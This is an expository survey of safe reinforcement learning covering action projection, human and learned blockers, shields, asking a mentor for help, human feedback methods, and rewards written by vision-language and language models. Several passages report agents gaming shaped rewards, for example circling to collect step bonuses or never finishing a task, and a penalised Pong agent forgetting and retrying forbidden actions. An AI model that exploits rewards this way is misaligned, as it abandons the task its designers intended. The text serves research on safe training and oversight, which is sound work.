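Nearest-action replacement is common when actions are continuous, like a steering angle, but it can hide from the agent how to improve. Suppose the safe range ends at 0.2 and the best angle is 0.1. Proposals of 0.3 and 0.5 both become 0.2 and earn the same reward, so an agent that proposes 0.4 gets no hint that it should steer less. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing and study how it depends on where the designer puts the correction.

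If the correction is the last layer of the policy network, the learning signal has to pass back through it. Proposals near 0.4 are all corrected to an angle of 0.2, so the gradient is zero. If the correction is outside the agent, a second network estimates the value of each proposal. The true values are flat beyond 0.2, but the network's estimates are approximate and may slope enough for the agent to follow. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable values are the same in both designs. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the correction was inside the policy.

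A penalty that grows with the size of the correction solves the problem whether the correction is made outside or inside the agent. If the penalty equals the distance, proposing 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.3 and proposing 0.3 a penalty of 0.1, so training pushes the agent towards the allowed actions. When the correction is outside the agent, the designer subtracts the penalty from the reward. When it is inside, the penalty becomes an extra term in the policy's training objective, and with this term the inside version matched or beat the outside one in a range of tasks. A fixed penalty for every correction would not restore the slope, because 0.3 and 0.5 would be penalised equally. Consistent with this, earlier experiments cited by Markgraf and colleagues found that agents with proportional penalties often did better than agents with fixed penalties or none.

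## Preventing catastrophes while the agent trains

As in the lava grid, an agent learns nothing from a penalty, however large, until it receives it. A neural network can generalize from that penalty to similar states, but only after at least one mistake. Saunders and colleagues therefore argue that an agent with no prior knowledge cannot learn by trial and error without causing at least one catastrophe.

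*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) reduces the problem to one choice. One action leads to "Heaven", where every later step gives a high reward, and the other leads to "Hell", where every later step gives a low reward and the agent can never leave. The agent can't tell beforehand which is which. If a coin toss decided which action led where, any learning algorithm would end up in Hell half the time. An accurate penalty for entering Hell would come one step too late. Better exploration doesn't help either, because the methods with the best regret guarantees try nearly everything.

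The agent must get the missing knowledge from another source. Simulators are of limited use because they reproduce people poorly, and tasks involving people are, as Saunders and colleagues point out, the ones where safety matters most. The agent could instead begin by imitating a human. This is much safer than beginning at random, but any deviation from the human's behaviour may be dangerous, and later reinforcement learning can introduce new mistakes.

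### A speed limit in Catcher

Abel and colleagues tested blocking in Catcher, a simplified version of the video game Pong. They added a speed limit for the paddle and a large negative reward for exceeding it. One agent could break the limit and take the penalty. A protocol program intercepted every action by the other agent that would have broken the limit. Both agents used the same policy gradient method.

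Over 400,000 actions, averaged across 16 trials, the unblocked agent's total return was about five times worse than the blocked agent's. By the end the unblocked agent was performing almost as well, so most of the gap came from early in training. Blocking caused some odd events, such as the game standing still when the agent tried to go too fast, but these did not visibly slow the agent's learning.

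The factor of five would change with the size of the penalty, so it is a poor guide to other tasks. The overseer was also a program rather than a person. It read the paddle's speed and checked each action, so oversight was effectively perfect and took no human time.

### Four and a half hours of human blocking

Saunders and colleagues used human overseers, two of the researchers, in the Atari games Pong, Space Invaders and Road Runner. For the first 4.5 hours of training, the game ran slowly while the overseer watched every frame and blocked catastrophic actions. The researchers then paused the game and trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the overseer's decisions. The Blocker replaced the overseer for another 12 to 24 hours of training, with the game at full speed.

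The Blocker scores each action and blocks those above a threshold. Blocking a harmless action loses only a little reward, which is better than allowing a catastrophe. The threshold can therefore start very low, even though this blocks many harmless actions, and then be raised until the agent can learn the game.

Nothing in an Atari game is truly catastrophic, so the researchers chose an outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe:

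| Game | Catastrophe | Response to a blocked action |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | The program sends "up" instead |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The program sends the same action without firing |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | The agent receives a penalty and chooses again |

To leave the Road Runner agent at least one move, the program always allowed the action with the lowest danger score, even if that action was dangerous.

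The comparison agents went through the same human phase. Afterwards they still received penalties for catastrophes, but nothing blocked the actions that caused them. Saunders and colleagues call this "human-trained reward shaping", although the extra reward is a penalty, not a difference of potentials. Potential-based shaping could not have given the agent a lasting reason to keep the paddle away from the bottom of the screen in Pong, because it leaves the best policies unchanged and the ordinary game has no penalty for being there.

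In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best score the agents achieved in a whole episode, so it outweighed anything an agent could gain from a catastrophe. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm clipped every reward to +1 or −1, which ruled out a penalty of that size.

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, the Blocker missed some dangers, but deaths fell from 5,000 to 100 per million frames.

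The penalised agents caused far fewer catastrophes than the unsupervised ones, but in all three games the rate did not appear to be approaching zero. They also improved more slowly than the blocked agents and scored lower overall. The blocked agents received penalties too, so their advantage came from the blocking.

### Why the penalised agents never stopped

A penalised agent still causes catastrophes after it has mastered Pong, although by then it has received the penalty often enough to have learned to avoid the zone. It might enter the zone by chance, because it samples its actions from a softmax policy, or it might have forgotten what it learned.

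To find out, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a blocked agent tried to enter the zone, since each attempt would have been a catastrophe without the Blocker. They removed the randomness by making the agent always take its most probable action, and stopped the learning by setting the learning rate to zero:

| Choice of action | Learning | Attempts per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Random | On | 0.012 |
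| Most probable | On | 0.079 |
| Random | Off | 0.003 |
| Most probable | Off | 0 |

Stopping the learning cut attempts at catastrophic actions by three-quarters when the agent chose actions at random, and to zero when it did not. Removing the randomness while learning continued increased the attempts. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the main cause was forgetting. Once the agent avoids the zone, it no longer receives the penalty, but updates from other situations still change parameters that affect whether it chooses the forbidden action. In the agent that had mastered Pong, the probability of a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3.

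Shared parameters can thus make an agent resume a forbidden action, just as they can make a needed action too rare. The randomness may have helped because an agent without it always takes its top-ranked action, so it enters the zone at every opportunity whenever the forbidden action ranks first. An agent that uses a table avoids these problems because the entry for a forbidden move changes only when the agent tries that move again.

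An agent that attempts 0.012 catastrophes per episode would cause one about every 83 episodes if nothing blocked it, for as long as it kept learning. Someone could stop the learning once the agent plays well, but they would have to do it when the agent was unlikely to take the forbidden action, and the agent could not improve after that. Saunders and colleagues instead keep the Blocker running permanently. They tested one learning algorithm in one game, and an agent that keeps replaying old penalties from a buffer may forget less.

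### What the overseer's time costs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour with a simple product:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe in one observation out of 166, and 120 attempts were enough to train the Blocker. The overseer therefore had to work for 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

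The overseer needed little time because the untrained agent attempted catastrophes so often. After 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid the zone, and only about one observation in 100,000 was an attempted catastrophe. Collecting 120 examples from this agent would take 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days without a break. That is about 600 times as long as with the untrained agent, because attempts would be that much rarer.

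The penalty for blocked actions makes this problem worse because it teaches the agent to avoid danger while the overseer is still collecting examples. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left. Once the overseer had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and rarely went near the other two. The researchers estimated that they would need 70 hours to see enough attempts to shoot all three barriers. They solved this by starting the agent in the centre or on the right in some episodes.

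Stricter safety requirements also need more examples. A classifier that catches all 120 test catastrophes could still miss up to 2.5 per cent of catastrophes, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the miss rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 catastrophes without a miss. At the initial rate of catastrophes in Pong, an overseer would need 46 days to collect them, and the result would hold only for catastrophes like those in the test.

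Some games would take far longer than Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. At 0.8 seconds per frame, a person would need two and a half years to watch all the frames.

Saunders and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the human labour. An agent trained in simulation to seek out catastrophes would supply examples faster. An overseer could rest while the agent is far from danger, as long as the program that decides when to call them back never misses a new danger. Abel and colleagues suggest creating artificial examples, for instance by adding noise to real states and keeping their labels. None of these methods helps with tasks that move too fast for a person, who needs at least a tenth of a second per decision.

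### Dangers that begin earlier

All the catastrophes in these three games were "locally avoidable", meaning the agent could still prevent them at the last moment. For example, a Pong paddle about to enter the forbidden zone only has to move up to avoid it. The overseer only had to see when a catastrophe was about to happen, and didn't need any skill at the game.

In Pong, by contrast, the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames before the ball passes the paddle, and by the end no action can save the point. Abel and colleagues give the example of a car, which can brake just before an obstacle if it is moving slowly but must brake earlier if it is moving fast. If the brakes slow a car by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second and 90 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. An overseer who steps in 50 metres before a wall would save the slow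 car but not the fast one. To save the fast car, the overseer has to block any action other than braking once the wall is 90 metres away, when nothing yet looks wrong.

### Shields that plan ahead

If the designer has a model of the task, a program can work out in advance when it becomes too late to prevent a catastrophe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) does this with a "shield", a program that checks each action against a formal rule.

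The main example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve has to keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry. Nobody knows beforehand which water levels let the heater use the least energy, so the agent has to learn them.

The designer writes the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually happen, and supplies a rough model of the tank. The program then treats the task as a game against the environment. It starts with the set of all states that break no rule and removes any state in which every available action could lead outside the set. It repeats this until no more states can be removed. The shield permits an action only if it leads to one of the remaining states whatever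 the environment does next.

For the tank, this means that the valve must not open when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second, with no outflow, would bring a tank holding 93 litres to 99, but would fill one holding 94. Blocking at the last moment would fail because the valve might not be allowed to close when an overflow is one second away.

The shield does not need to model the heater, because the heater has no bearing on the safety rules. It also forbids as little as possible, ruling out an action only if that action could lead to a violation in the model. It can either mask unsafe actions or replace them. In both cases it has to stay on after training, because the final policy may still include unsafe actions.

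The guarantee depends on the model. If the pipe could deliver 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres might bring the level to 102. Provably safe reinforcement learning, as Krasowski and colleagues use the term, requires a model that covers everything that matters for safety, though it can be much simpler than the real system. The check may reject a safe action but must never accept an unsafe one, and every state that an accepted action can lead to must have a safe action available.

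Methods for preventing catastrophes during training can replace an unsafe action, project it onto the nearest safe one, or mask it. In tests on a pendulum and a simulated drone, all three types kept the agents safe throughout. Replacement performed best on average, so the simplest method may be good enough when the model is sound.

Designers often prove something weaker than complete safety. A robot that has stopped can't prevent someone from running into it, so the proof may leave out unavoidable accidents that others cause. Alshiekh and colleagues' method for building a shield is also restricted to small models because, as Krasowski and colleagues note, the time it takes grows exponentially with the number of states in the model.

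### Learning the shield as well

When no model is available, the agent can try to learn a shield from experience. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a task policy to earn reward and, at the same time, a backup policy that learns only to minimize the chance of ever breaking a rule.

Before each step, the shield estimates how likely a violation is if the agent takes the proposed action and the backup policy makes every later choice. If this risk is below a set limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy acts. A car may therefore keep accelerating as long as the backup policy could still stop it in time.

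The method limits the risk of a violation but does not aim to eliminate it. Suppose the designer accepts a 5 per cent chance of a violation in an episode of 400 steps and divides it evenly, so that each step has a limit of 0.0125 per cent. After the last action the shield approves, the backup policy is in control and the remaining risk is below that step's limit. Adding the limits for all earlier steps gives at most 5 per cent. The proof assumes that the backup policy alone would meet the 5 per cent limit from the start and that the shield's estimates are correct.

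How soon the estimates are correct depends on what the designer knows. If the designer supplies the exact transition probabilities, the guarantee holds from the first step. If the agent has to estimate them, it must first try every action in every state many times. For a grid with 400 states and the limits above, the theorem requires around 400 billion tries of each action in each state, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. A third version learns the risk directly, without estimating transitions, and its guarantee holds only once learning has converged. In both learning versions, the agent discovers danger by breaking the rules, much as a penalised agent does.

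A small version of Pac-Man illustrates the difference. The agent earned 1 for collecting a piece of food and had to avoid a ghost in at least 99 per cent of episodes. These are averages over the last 100 episodes of training:

| Method | Reward | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning alone | 0.99 | 40% |
| Q-learning with a penalty | 0.93 | 88% |
| Shield that learns the risk directly | 0.91 | 89% |
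| Shield with estimated transitions | 0.06 | 98% |
| Shield with known transitions | 1.00 | 99.7% |

The shield with known transitions met the safety target without reducing the reward. The shield that learned the risk directly was hardly safer than using a penalty, and with the shield that used estimated transitions, the agent got almost no food. This task was one of the larger ones, with 8,124 states, and the learned shields usually met their targets in the smaller ones. These figures cover only the end of training, not any earlier violations.

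Goodall and Belardinelli also tried a version with neural networks in the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The shielded agent broke this rule about a seventh as often as the same agent without a shield, and scored about the same. A penalty whose size changed automatically during training reduced violations slightly more, but the score fell from 2,440 to 580. In three simulated driving tasks, the shield led to fewer violations than the adjustable penalty but also to lower scores.

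### Combining shaping with a shield

Shaping can help the backup policy learn. To check a rule like the one about divers, the program must track how close the agent is to breaking it. Goodall and Belardinelli turned this record into a potential in two ways and added the difference in potential to the backup policy's penalty. "Automated" shaping penalized the policy for moving closer to a violation. "Cycle-based" shaping encouraged it to return quickly to the point where the rule starts afresh, as when the submarine surfaces.

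In a grid task, automated shaping made the shielded agent's learning slightly unstable and left it with a worse policy. Cycle-based shaping made learning steadier and led to the best policy. Both had larger effects on a Q-learner with a penalty but no shield. Automated shaping made that agent stop pursuing reward altogether, while cycle-based shaping improved both its safety and its reward. Goodall and Belardinelli explain that small changes in a penalty can upset the balance between reward and safety. The shielded agent learns the two separately, which may be why automated shaping did it less harm.

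The policy invariance theorem covers only which policies are best, so neither result follows from it. It also requires finite potentials, whereas cycle-based shaping gives violations infinite potential. With only one grid tested, it is hard to say which potentials would help elsewhere.

These experiments changed the safety cost. Adding a potential to the task's reward instead should be easier to get right. Alshiekh and colleagues show that a shield used as a mask turns the task into a new Markov decision process, with the unsafe actions removed and the shield's memory added to the state. The policy invariance theorem applies to this process too, so a potential does not change which of the permitted policies is best. A shield built from a model does not depend on rewards, so the potential can't weaken it. A designer could therefore use a potential to speed up learning and a shield for safety,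 and keep both guarantees, as long as the shield stays fixed during training.

### Asking for help

Plaut and colleagues study an agent that gets no second attempts in a setting where some mistakes are permanent. The agent decides when to ask a mentor, who then shows it what they would do. This method requires neither a model nor an overseer who watches every step.

At each step, a learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent looks for an earlier state in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If such a state is similar enough to the current one, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor and takes the action the mentor chooses. It also occasionally asks at random, so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

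This works if advice carries over between similar states. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray should usually apply to a 3.1-millimetre spot too. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 millimetres, the agent's measure of similarity has to treat the two spots as different.

Under this and some standard assumptions, the agent's risk of catastrophe approaches the mentor's as the planned number of steps T grows. Both the number of questions and the total reward lost compared with the mentor grow no faster than about

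T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of values that describe a state. The exponent is below 1, so the agent asks less and less often on average. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unlimited environment where mistakes may be permanent.

The improvement is very slow when states are complicated. Ignoring constants, the agent needs to ask about 32,000 questions in a million steps if one number describes the state, but about 530,000 if ten numbers do. With ten numbers, it would need 10²² steps before it asked only once every ten steps. Plaut and colleagues expect that a set of examples collected in advance would considerably reduce the number of questions.

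They do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use. It asks too many questions, and it needs a perfect way to measure how unfamiliar a state is, which nobody has for complex inputs such as camera images. If the agent mistakes a new danger for something familiar, it acts without asking.

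## Advice from real people and from language models

Most experiments on human advice replace the person with a program that already has a good policy. Unlike the program, people get tired and annoyed, and they don't use each kind of feedback exactly as the designer intended. This causes the most trouble when their feedback goes into the agent's reward.

### What people mean by a reward

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, used a simulated robot to test whether people who control an agent's reward use it to score what the agent has just done, as designers usually assume. People praised more than they punished, and they changed how they taught as they formed an idea of how the robot learned. In a companion paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) reported that people also gave rewards to steer the robot's next actions.

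Both habits mislead an ordinary learner. Q-learning credits a reward to the action that came just before it, so praise meant to point the robot towards a bowl raises the value of whatever it did last. Too much praise can also teach the robot to put off finishing because it earns more reward by delaying, as happened with the bonus for steps towards the goal.

In *Teachable Robots* (2008), Thomaz and Breazeal looked for remedies through five experiments, which MacQuarrie (2012) summarises. A simulated robot called Sophie had to learn to bake a cake. When people could only reward and punish it, 17 of 18 succeeded. In the second experiment, some people could also guide Sophie before it acted. This narrowed its choices, much as pruning does, and Sophie needed 39 per cent fewer actions to learn the task.

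In the later experiments, Sophie gazed at an object for longer when it was less certain what to do, and people responded with more guidance at those moments and less at others. When people could reward the robot itself, separately from the rest of the scene, their praise and punishment became more balanced, perhaps because some of the earlier praise was only encouragement. Sophie also learned faster when it could undo a bad action, which agrees with Whitehead's result for learners with an outside critic.

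In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) offer a more general explanation. A teacher may intend a reward as something for the learner to collect, or as a sign that an action was correct. For a single choice, such as which lever to press, both intentions lead to the same feedback. Over a sequence of moves, the feedback can differ, because a teacher who is only signalling may create a loop that lets the learner keep collecting rewards.

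Suppose an owner wants a dog to walk along three path cells, A, B and C, and then enter the house. A flowerbed touches both A and C. The owner gives +1 for every correct move and −1 for every wrong one. From C, the dog can step into the flowerbed (−1), step out onto A (+1), and walk to B (+1) and C (+1). Each lap earns 2, ignoring discounting, while entering the house earns 1 and ends the game. Every piece of feedback is accurate, but a dog that maximises reward will never go inside. To prevent this, the owner would have to penalise stepping into the flowerbed by more than 3 or reward the walk less.

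A learner avoids this problem if it treats feedback as evidence of which behaviour the teacher is trying to teach. Suppose it starts out undecided between two actions and assumes that the teacher's feedback is right 90 per cent of the time. One word of praise makes it 90 per cent sure that the praised action is correct, and a second makes it 99 per cent sure. More praise on later laps gives it no reason to go round again.

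Ho and colleagues ran three sets of experiments with virtual dogs. In the first, people gave feedback on individual moves. In the second, they taught a dog programmed to improve over time. The third used real learning algorithms, so people could see the effect of their teaching and adjust it. Some of these algorithms maximised reward, while others treated feedback as a sign of which actions were right. In all three sets, people were strongly biased towards using rewards as signs. Designers should therefore expect even careful teachers to create loops of actions that earn net positive reward, and should not rely on them to notice and remove these loops.

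### Feedback that depends on what the agent does now

TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, avoids these loops by never adding up a person's ratings over time. It trains a model to predict how the person would rate each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. The dog would walk straight into the house, because the correct move has the highest rating in every cell.

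This works if an action's rating stays the same, but MacGlashan and colleagues showed in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) that people's ratings change with the agent's current behaviour. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes one such strategy, in which the trainer praises a mediocre action while it is an improvement and criticises it once the agent can do better. A learner that assumes one fixed rating per action would average the praise and criticism and treat the action as neutral.

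MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles the advantage, which is an action's value minus the average value of what the agent currently does. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 0.5 and 1. If the agent takes the first action 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, its average is 0.1, so the second action has an advantage of +0.4. If the agent later takes the second action 70 per cent of the time and the third 30 per cent, its average rises to 0.65 and the second action's advantage falls to −0.15.

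Their algorithm, COACH, is a policy gradient method that uses the person's feedback in place of the advantage. Praise makes an action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. Silence counts as an advantage of zero, which changes nothing, so the trainer can stop praising a habit once the agent has learned it. A learner that instead treats silence as a rating of zero will forget the habit when the praise stops. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach several behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. Arumugam and colleagues later adapted COACH to neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019). They first train part of the network without any feedback, which leaves less for the trainer to teach.

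COACH converges only to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. It also depends on what the trainer's feedback means. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) considered trainers who judge whether an action is right, who give it an immediate reward, or who report its advantage. COACH can learn sub-optimal behaviour from all three. They prove that a variant that learns in episodes converges with all three, which is useful because a designer rarely knows in advance which kind of trainer the agent will have.

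### Changing the agent's choices instead of its rewards

Designers can also combine a person's feedback with the task's own reward. Let H(s, a) be the person's judgement of an action and β its weight. Knox and Stone's comparisons included these four methods:

| Method | How the agent uses H |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Adds βH to the reward |
| Q augmentation | Adds βH to the Q-value |
| Action biasing | Adds βH to the Q-value only when choosing an action |
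| Control sharing | Sometimes takes the action with the highest H, and otherwise makes its own choice |

In the first method, the agent learns values for the task's reward plus the person's, and those values reflect any loops that repeatedly earn reward. Under action biasing, the Q-values contain only the task's reward, so the designer can remove the person's influence at any time by setting β to zero. Behboudian and colleagues' policy invariant explicit shaping is essentially action biasing with a weight that decreases over time.

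Knox and Stone found that the methods that influenced the choice of action did better. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive RL via Online Human Demonstrations*, repeated the comparison in Pac-Man and cart-pole with both simulated and real trainers. At some steps the trainer chose an action, which received a positive score in H, and all the other actions received a negative score of the same size.

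With real people, action biasing and control sharing were generally more efficient than reward shaping and Q augmentation, but the difference came from Pac-Man. In cart-pole, all four methods performed about the same and only slightly better than plain Q-learning. In Pac-Man, an occasional mistake by the trainer could mislead the action-biasing agent, and sometimes switching to the other methods early in training helped. With simulated trainers, no method was best at every level of accuracy, and the two reward-side methods needed a small β to work well.

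Agents learned better from real people than from a simulated trainer that followed the optimal policy. Yu and colleagues suggest that people's choices contain more useful information, for instance because people explore or seek out situations close to danger. They don't say how many people took part, so the result is more a reason to distrust simulated trainers than a measure of how well people train agents.

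Policy shaping, the method by Griffith and colleagues that multiplies the agent's action probabilities by probabilities based on feedback, allows for mistakes explicitly. Let C be the probability that a piece of feedback is right, and d the number of times the person has called an action right minus the number of times they have called it wrong. In its basic form, the probability that the action is good is

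C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

With C = 0.8, one "right" gives a probability of 0.8 and three give 0.98. With C = 0.55, three give only 0.65. If C is 0.5, the feedback is noise and the probability stays at 0.5. If a trainer praises an action early on and later criticises it equally often, d returns to zero and the agent falls back on its own experience.

### Telling an agent what to do

Feedback on past actions conveys a plan slowly. If only one of four possible moves is correct, an agent that tries them in random order needs 2.25 judgements on average to identify it, while a single instruction such as "go right" is enough. The agent in *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2019) follows each such instruction for a set number of steps, unless the person gives a new one, and then returns to its own learning. It also stores the instruction it followed in each state and follows it again whenever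 it revisits that state. A later instruction replaces the stored one, so people can correct their mistakes.

Krening and Feigh first tested the method with simulated teachers in Radiation World, a game in which the agent has to find an injured person and carry them to the exit. Given two instructions, "down" and "right", each lasting five steps, the agent reached the exit in ten steps from the first episode on and earned a reward of 102. Given four instructions, it took a safer route away from the radiation, reaching the exit in 12 steps with a reward of 100.

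The simulations also gave a misleading result. When the simulated teacher gave advice 20 per cent of the time, agents that followed each instruction for five steps did better at first but worse later than agents that followed it for one step. They kept walking into walls because an old instruction had spread to cells where it made no sense, and the teacher took many episodes to correct it. A person would notice the problem and correct it at once, so a designer relying on the simulation alone might have rejected the setting that suits people best.

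In the experiment with people, 24 participants aged 18 to 62 each trained two agents by voice, in random order. One used Newtonian action advice and recognized four words, "up", "down", "left" and "right". The other used policy shaping and learned from praise and criticism in the participants' own words. The action advice agent took less time to train, took fewer steps per episode and earned a higher average reward. Participants also found it less frustrating, more intelligent and clearer in how it used their input. The number of inputs did not differ significantly between the two.

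The experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of instructions, because only the instructed agent repeated each input over several steps and only the policy shaping agent depended on software to classify free speech as positive or negative. Participants could also stop whenever they liked, so a short training time may partly reflect impatience. Since both methods act on the agent's choices, the result provides little evidence about reward shaping. The experiment does show that the form of the advice matters a great deal even when the effort is about the same.

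The participants' explanations are useful for any kind of guidance. Participants said they were frustrated when they felt powerless, when they couldn't tell why the agent acted as it did, when instructions were complicated and when the agent did not respond immediately. None of them mentioned training time or reward. Krening and Feigh had earlier found that an agent that follows advice only some of the time annoys people because it seems to ignore them. Agents that use control sharing follow advice only some of the time, and an agent whose advice fades will eventually do the same.

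For the same reason, a teacher may not want policy invariance. Someone who prefers the safer route in Radiation World is asking the agent to give up two points. Potential-based shaping would let the agent return to the shorter route once it learned that this route gives more reward. If the teacher's preference is part of the task, it belongs in the task's reward or in a lasting restriction on the agent's actions.

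### Models that judge progress

A model that compares images can stand in for a person who rates progress. The vision-language models that Müller and Kudenko use to build potentials are small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and their answers are often wrong. To measure this, Müller and Kudenko took 100 images per task from successful attempts by a simulated robot arm and had a model compare every pair in both orders:

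| Task | Correct answers | Answers favouring the second image |
|---|---|---|
| Open microwave | 75% | 40% |
| Turn on burner | 70% | 41% |
| Flip light switch | 60% | 56% |
| Press button | 59% | 81% |
| Open window | 55% | 94% |
| Open door | 49% | 89% |
| Open drawer | 48% | 93% |

Always picking the second image would score 49.5 per cent. The first three tasks used a different model from the last four, so the table shows a strong order bias in only one of the two models.

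During training, they ask about each pair once, in one order. Asking in both orders and keeping only the pairs with consistent answers would remove much of the bias. For the window task, the published counts imply that this would keep at most 639 of the 4,950 pairs, but at least 90 per cent of those would be correct. It would require at least 15 questions for each usable answer. The filter would not help with the drawer task, where the consistent answers were wrong more often than right.

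Despite these errors, the agent learned faster with the potentials than with the sparse reward alone on all five tasks with better-than-chance labels. On the button task, it also learned faster than with a reward that people had designed using information hidden from the agent. The door and drawer tasks showed a slight gain. Müller and Kudenko also tried adding the model's learned score directly to the reward. This worked about as well as the potentials on the window and microwave tasks but hindered learning on the button, burner and light switch tasks, where errors in the labels rewarded the wrong behaviour.

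In a harsher test on the door task, they replaced the model with a program that gave a fixed share of wrong answers, and trained 20 agents at each level of accuracy. Agents learned clearly faster when at least 60 per cent of the answers were right. When most answers were wrong, agents tended to start more slowly than with no shaping, but they still learned the task, even when every answer was wrong. Unlike in the corridor, the agents' own exploration was evidently enough to overcome bad advice.

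The same error rates would be much more dangerous in a mask. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly forbidding the only good action in each state, independently of the other states. A route of 13 moves then has a 0.95¹³, or about 51 per cent, chance of staying open. At an error rate of 25 per cent, the chance is about 2 per cent. A designer who wants a model to write a mask needs far more accurate answers, or a way for the agent to override them.

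Models vary widely in speed. *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text as lists of numbers, to measure how closely a camera image matches a description such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open". It subtracts a penalty for similarity to the starting image. This takes about 5 milliseconds per image, while having a model write a caption first takes about 2 seconds. Scoring a million images would take 83 minutes with the first method and 23 days with the second. A person working without a break at the Pong overseer's pace of 0.8 seconds per observation would need nine days. CLIP also put stages of a task in the right order slightly more often, 72 per cent of the time against 67 per cent for the best captioning method.

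Zhang and colleagues report faster learning and higher success rates on simulated robot tasks when they add this signal to hand-designed rewards. They call the score a potential, but their reward is not purely potential-based because it includes a bonus for every step the agent spends near the goal. At their default settings, an agent that stays at a score of 0.8 collects about 0.37 per step, so in a task that ends on success with a reward of 1, it would collect more reward by never finishing.

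### Reward functions written by language models

A language model can also write the reward as a program, which then runs without calling the model at each step. Wang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards for grid tasks from a text description. The first drafts failed in two main ways. Some rewarded ordinary steps so heavily that they outweighed the reward for completing the task. One gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and reached the goal in only about 5 per cent of episodes. Other drafts contained errors about the environment, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to have any effect.

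To repair a draft, a program trains an agent on it for 500 episodes, measures the reward and the success rate, and turns suspicious patterns into written warnings. The language model then revises the code, up to three times in all. The table shows the average success rate over the last 100 of 3,000 training episodes, with ten random seeds:

| Task | No shaping | First draft | After repair | Written by people |
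|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a key, open a door (8 by 8 grid) | 2% | 58% | 98% | 100% |
| Find a key along a corridor | 12% | 31% | 87% | 29% |
| Cross a gap in a lava wall | 64% | 38% | 54% | 63% |
| Find a goal in four rooms | 27% | 20% | 23% | 18% |

Rewards from both kinds of author hurt performance in the four-room task, where adding no extra reward worked best. Repair helped most in tasks with clear intermediate steps that a reward could mark. Extra training does not explain this gain, because the first drafts still reached only 58 and 55 per cent on the two key tasks when given as many episodes as the repaired versions.

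Most of the benefit seems to come from telling the language model what usually goes wrong. When it saw only the measurements, the revised rewards reached 69 per cent on the door task and 12 per cent in the corridor. When it was given a general list of common mistakes but no specific warnings, the rewards reached 88 and 71 per cent. The remaining gap to the full method could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues then gave the model the list and a complete description of the environment from the start, and also tried two stronger models. Repair now changed the success rate by −6 to +16 percentage points across six combinations of model and task, and no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Claude Opus 5 went from 84 to almost 100 per cent in the corridor with repair, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's first drafts already scored above 99 per cent on the door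 task. A designer should therefore improve the instructions before building a repair system.

The warning about reward loops hurt performance in running tasks before Wang and colleagues switched it off for them. In Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward, the warning appeared every time and led the language model to remove useful bonuses. Agents trained this way scored 525, while agents with the ordinary reward and the same total number of episodes scored 882. Even in the key corridor, turning off the warning raised the success rate from 71 to 100 per cent, although with only three seeds per setting.

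Drafts from the same model also vary widely. Wang and colleagues trained agents on five first drafts for the door task, using the same five random seeds for each. The choice of draft accounted for about 96 per cent of the variation in success, and the seed for almost none. Researchers therefore learn little about other drafts by running one draft many times. Writing several drafts, testing each briefly and keeping the one with the highest task success worked about as well as repair, and it doesn't require diagnosing what went wrong.
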